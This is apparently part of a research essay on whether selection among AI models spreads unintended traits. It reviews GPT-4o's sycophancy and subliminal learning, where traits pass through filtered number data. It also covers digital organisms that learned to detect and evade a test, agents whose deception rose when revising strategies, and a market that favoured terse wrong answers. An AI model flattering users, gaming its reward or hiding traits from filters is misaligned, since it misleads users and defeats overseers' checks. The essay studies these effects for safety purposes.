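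Training seems to have produced the flattery, and the trial with users was a small act of selection that let it through. There was only one round of selection, so changes could not accumulate. The quick reversal supports the view that AI is domesticated, but the reversal depended on the change being large enough to notice. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had added a fifth as much flattery, users might have got used to it.

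### Inheritance through unrelated data

Developers might hope to keep flattery or deception out of later models by filtering the data that one model produces for training another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass through data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

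1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student", usually a copy of the same original model, on the numbers that remain.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Student models sometimes named cats, in replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) builds on the version of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. It extends the procedure to favourite actors and politicians, and uses chess moves as well as numbers as training data. It compares each student with another whose teacher had no special instruction, so that a general effect of training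 on numbers isn't mistaken for inheritance.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing a starting point. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this could work. Both weights start at 0 in teacher and student. The numbers a model writes depend on a + b, and its bias toward cats depends on b alone. In the teacher, b has risen to 1 while a has stayed at 0, so a + b = 1. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers changes both weights equally, because both affect the numbers equally, and the student ends with a = b = 0.5. It has acquired half the teacher's bias toward cats, although its training data contained only numbers. If the bias depended on a − b instead, the same training would leave the student's bias at 0.

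Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile product of LoRA, a method that reduces computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and 50.4 percent afterwards. When the researchers removed the standing instructions that the model had seen in training, the figure fell to 12.9 percent. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights.

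In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when all the weights were trained, though in a much smaller model. They counted a training run as a clear transfer if the student favoured the target animal more than every student in the control group did. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 percent of runs showed clear transfer, and the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19 percent of runs showed clear transfer, and the median rise was 0.8 percentage points. Some preference even transferred between different model families.

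Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched them only in frequency. These still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in the Pythia models. Someone reading the data would probably not notice this. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that filtering data by its meaning may not be enough to control what a student inherits.

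These experiments test only inheritance, since a fondness for cats doesn't help a model gain successors. An inherited trait also tends to fade unless selection favours it. If each student picks up half its teacher's preference, only an eighth is left after three transfers. But the experiments show that a hidden trait can survive a filter, which selection of hidden traits would require. They also suggest that hidden traits will pass most easily within a lineage, since transfer is strongest between copies of the same model.

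### Family resemblance among open models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for inheritance on a much larger scale. They reconstructed family trees from records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with an IBM model and contains 147 models across five generations. Models in the same family had more similar metadata, such as licences, languages and tasks, than random pairs did. Siblings, however, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

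Random mutation wouldn't produce that pattern. Take a trait with two possible values, and suppose that each child differs from its parent with probability m. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − m. Two siblings match if both kept the parent's value or both changed it, which has probability:

(1 − m)² + m²

Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only in traits that most children change in the same direction, so m must be greater than one half. If 70 percent of children change, for example, siblings match 58 percent of the time, but parent and child match only 30 percent of the time (1 − m).

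Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation among these models is fast and directed. Licences changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 cases of inheritance, and 84 percent of those changes followed a single order, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Models that listed many languages tended to have descendants that listed only English. A child model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

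The researchers suggest that models are responding to pressure from the market and from developers' habits. They may be right, but the pressure acts on the people who make the copies. Whoever adapts a model also chooses its licence, so the drift belongs to the transmission term, as it did when Nettle's singers simplified the songs they heard. People chose each step without planning the overall trend. To find selection, researchers could use the same family trees to check whether models with permissive licences are adapted more often. Finding out whether deception runs in families would require testing the models themselves, because metadata don't record it.

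Models with long lineages are also still a small part of what people use. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face go to systems that have been adapted two or more times.

### Parasites and cheats in digital evolution

The clearest cases of selection for unintended traits come from much simpler programs. The ecologist Thomas Ray built the artificial world Tierra in the early 1990s and started it with a program that could copy itself. Random copying errors soon produced shorter programs that had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites spread because a shorter program takes less time to copy. Ray neither designed nor rewarded them, and no program was being trained, so selection is the only one of the three causes that fits.

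*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of this kind from more than 50 researchers. It distinguishes open competition, as in Tierra, from experiments in which a researcher sets a fitness function, a score that determines which programs reproduce. In these experiments, which are closer to horse breeding, programs often scored well in ways that defeated the purpose of the score.

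The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then started to rise again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying when they met them. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself in the real environment.

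None of Ofria's organisms understood that it was being tested. Imperfect culling was enough to produce behavior that looked like strategic deception, much as Müller and colleagues would predict. But the organisms reproduced on their own and had a great many generations to stumble on a way past the test, whereas AI developers decide which models to copy and usually have only a few generations of them.

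### Populations that became more cooperative, or less

Selection among language models doesn't always favour selfishness. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and a recipient gets twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment was run five times for each of three models, with ten generations per run.

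Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Those running on GPT-4o became less so in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little overall change. All three causes of drift may have contributed:

- **Chance:** Claude's agents failed to establish cooperation in two of five runs. They had begun by giving away 44 and 47 percent of their resources on average, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the successful runs, so small differences at the start may have decided the outcome.
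- **Selection:** In the most successful Claude run, the more generous agents were the likelier survivors in six generations. In the best GPT-4o run, this happened in only two.
- **A bias in copying:** New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. This would change the average even if survival were random.

Vallinder and Hughes say they can't rule out the copying bias. It has the same role here as a side effect of training, because it would change the copies no matter which agents survive.

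Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, with 512 users over 2,000 generations. Each user chose one of three models and told it to write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy for a game. Users then tended to imitate those who had earned more. In groups of 64, 9 to 19 percent of users still favoured the public-spirited setting at the end, depending on the game. In groups of four, 18 to 56 percent did.

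Group size matters because players lose more by helping in larger groups. In one of the games, a player who contributes one unit to a common fund gets back 2/n in a group of n, which is half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of contributors, who then do well enough for others to copy them.

But the users in this simulation knew what they were choosing, and selfishness spread because it benefited them. Game theory can explain that without biology. The same is true of *CoopEval* (2026), where better-performing models gradually displace others in a mixed population, just as they would if buyers compared the scores and chose the better models.

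### A market that favoured wrong answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, removed that difficulty by not telling the agents how payment worked. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a prompt reworded from that of one of the five most profitable agents. The model that reworded the prompts did not know how payment worked either, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback.

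Each of the three conditions had ten runs. In the first, the market fined agents for wrong answers. In the second, it charged them for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. In the third, agents disappeared and became parents at random.

| What determined survival | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Fines for wrong answers** | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
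| **Charges for tokens** | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| **Chance** | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When tokens cost one unit each, an agent that used 309 per answer lost 209 a round and went bankrupt in the fifth, while one that used fewer than 100 could survive indefinitely. Prompts that told the agent to skip its working therefore had more successors, and by the last rounds some contained phrases like "Silence is mandatory". Agents that didn't write out their working usually got the sum wrong.

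The random condition makes this much stronger evidence for selection than a trend alone. Without selection, accuracy tended to rise, perhaps because the model that reworded the prompts often added requests for care, although with ten runs this could be chance. The token penalty left accuracy 57 points below the random condition. Chance also had an effect on lineages. On average, random removal cut the 20 founding lineages to about seven and left the largest with 32 percent of the population, even though no lineage had an advantage. Under the token penalty, the largest lineage had 93 percent.

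However, short answers helped an agent survive, and wrong answers spread only because short answers tended to be less accurate, just as high-yielding cows tend to give thinner milk. Accuracy and the number of tokens used had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents. Under Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard, this was selection for short answers but not for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues had chosen traits they knew were linked, and nobody in their market was trying to keep the answers correct.

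### The explanation by training target

Most of these results can also be explained without evolution. Christiano warned that machine learning gets people what they can measure, which may not be what they want. Computer scientists call such failures reward hacking or specification gaming. On this explanation, El and Zou trained their models to please an audience when they should also have rewarded truth, and OpenAI gave too much weight to thumbs-up ratings.

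The explanation seems complete for those two cases. Each involves a single round of training, and a better target would fix it. The explanation also covers Ying and colleagues' agents, which revised their instructions to win, and Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning.

It partly explains the market for arithmetic too. Pilgrim and colleagues say that their result is not ordinary reward hacking, because they gave the agents no reward to exploit. But they accept that their design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. A critic could reply that the market paid for any answer, right or wrong, and that a manager who knew that short answers were often wrong could have predicted the collapse from the prices. Paying only for correct answers would be the obvious fix.

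Yet the prices alone didn't cause the collapse, which also depended on which agents were copied. If the experimenters had kept the same prices but removed agents at random, bankruptcy would have had no consequences and the terse prompts would have had no advantage. A critic could widen "training target" to include whatever determines which systems get copied, but that would just restate the selection account. It would also be odd to call a target badly chosen when nobody chose it, as in Tierra, or when it is the sum of many customers' habits.

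The rival reading is also hard to apply to subliminal learning, but for a different reason. The student model was trained to continue lists of numbers, and nothing was wrong with that target. Its fondness for cats came from the teacher model, so changing the teacher would have prevented it, while improving the target would not. Explaining such a trait therefore requires knowing the model's ancestry as well as its training goal.

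### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines competing models, several generations of inheritance and developers who are trying to remove the trait. Pilgrim and colleagues had selection and a proper control, but no developers trying to remove the trait. Ying and colleagues asked some agents to revise their strategies towards honesty, and deception fell to about 40 percent of turns in some models, but the study had only one revision and no population. Ofria tried to remove a trait over many generations, but in programs far simpler than a language model. Willis and colleagues suggest testing whether developers could change the outcome by training models to be more public-spirited or by giving them different default instructions.

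The experiment could start with 40 variants of one open model that differ slightly in how much they flatter. Several teams, acting as rival labs, would each manage some of them. Users would choose among the models without knowing which was which, and each new generation would take its weights and training data from existing models. The teams would have a limited budget for finding flattery and training it out. A separate group would measure flattery with tests hidden from the teams, since a team could otherwise train its models to pass them. Running ten generations would give selection time to have an effect, and repeating the experiment at least ten times would show how much of the result was luck.

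The important comparison is between four versions of the experiment:

| | Parents picked at random | Parents picked by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams leave flattery alone** | Drift from training and copying | The same drift plus selection |
| **Teams try to remove flattery** | How well correction works by itself | Whether selection undoes the correction |

Suppose average flattery starts at 0.40 and the teams try to remove it. If it ends at 0.20 with random parents but 0.45 with popular ones, selection has more than cancelled the correction, even though the teams used the same training target in both versions. If it ends near 0.20 in both, the selection account has failed in its most important case. Another version could put a single team in charge of all the models. If flattery still rose just as much, ending the race between labs wouldn't be enough to stop it.

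The experiment need not be very expensive. One ten-generation run by Vallinder and Hughes cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though their agents inherited only written strategies. Retraining 40 models for ten generations would cost far more, but small open models like those El and Zou used would be good enough for a first attempt. Finding enough real users would be harder, and simulated users may not respond to flattery as people do.
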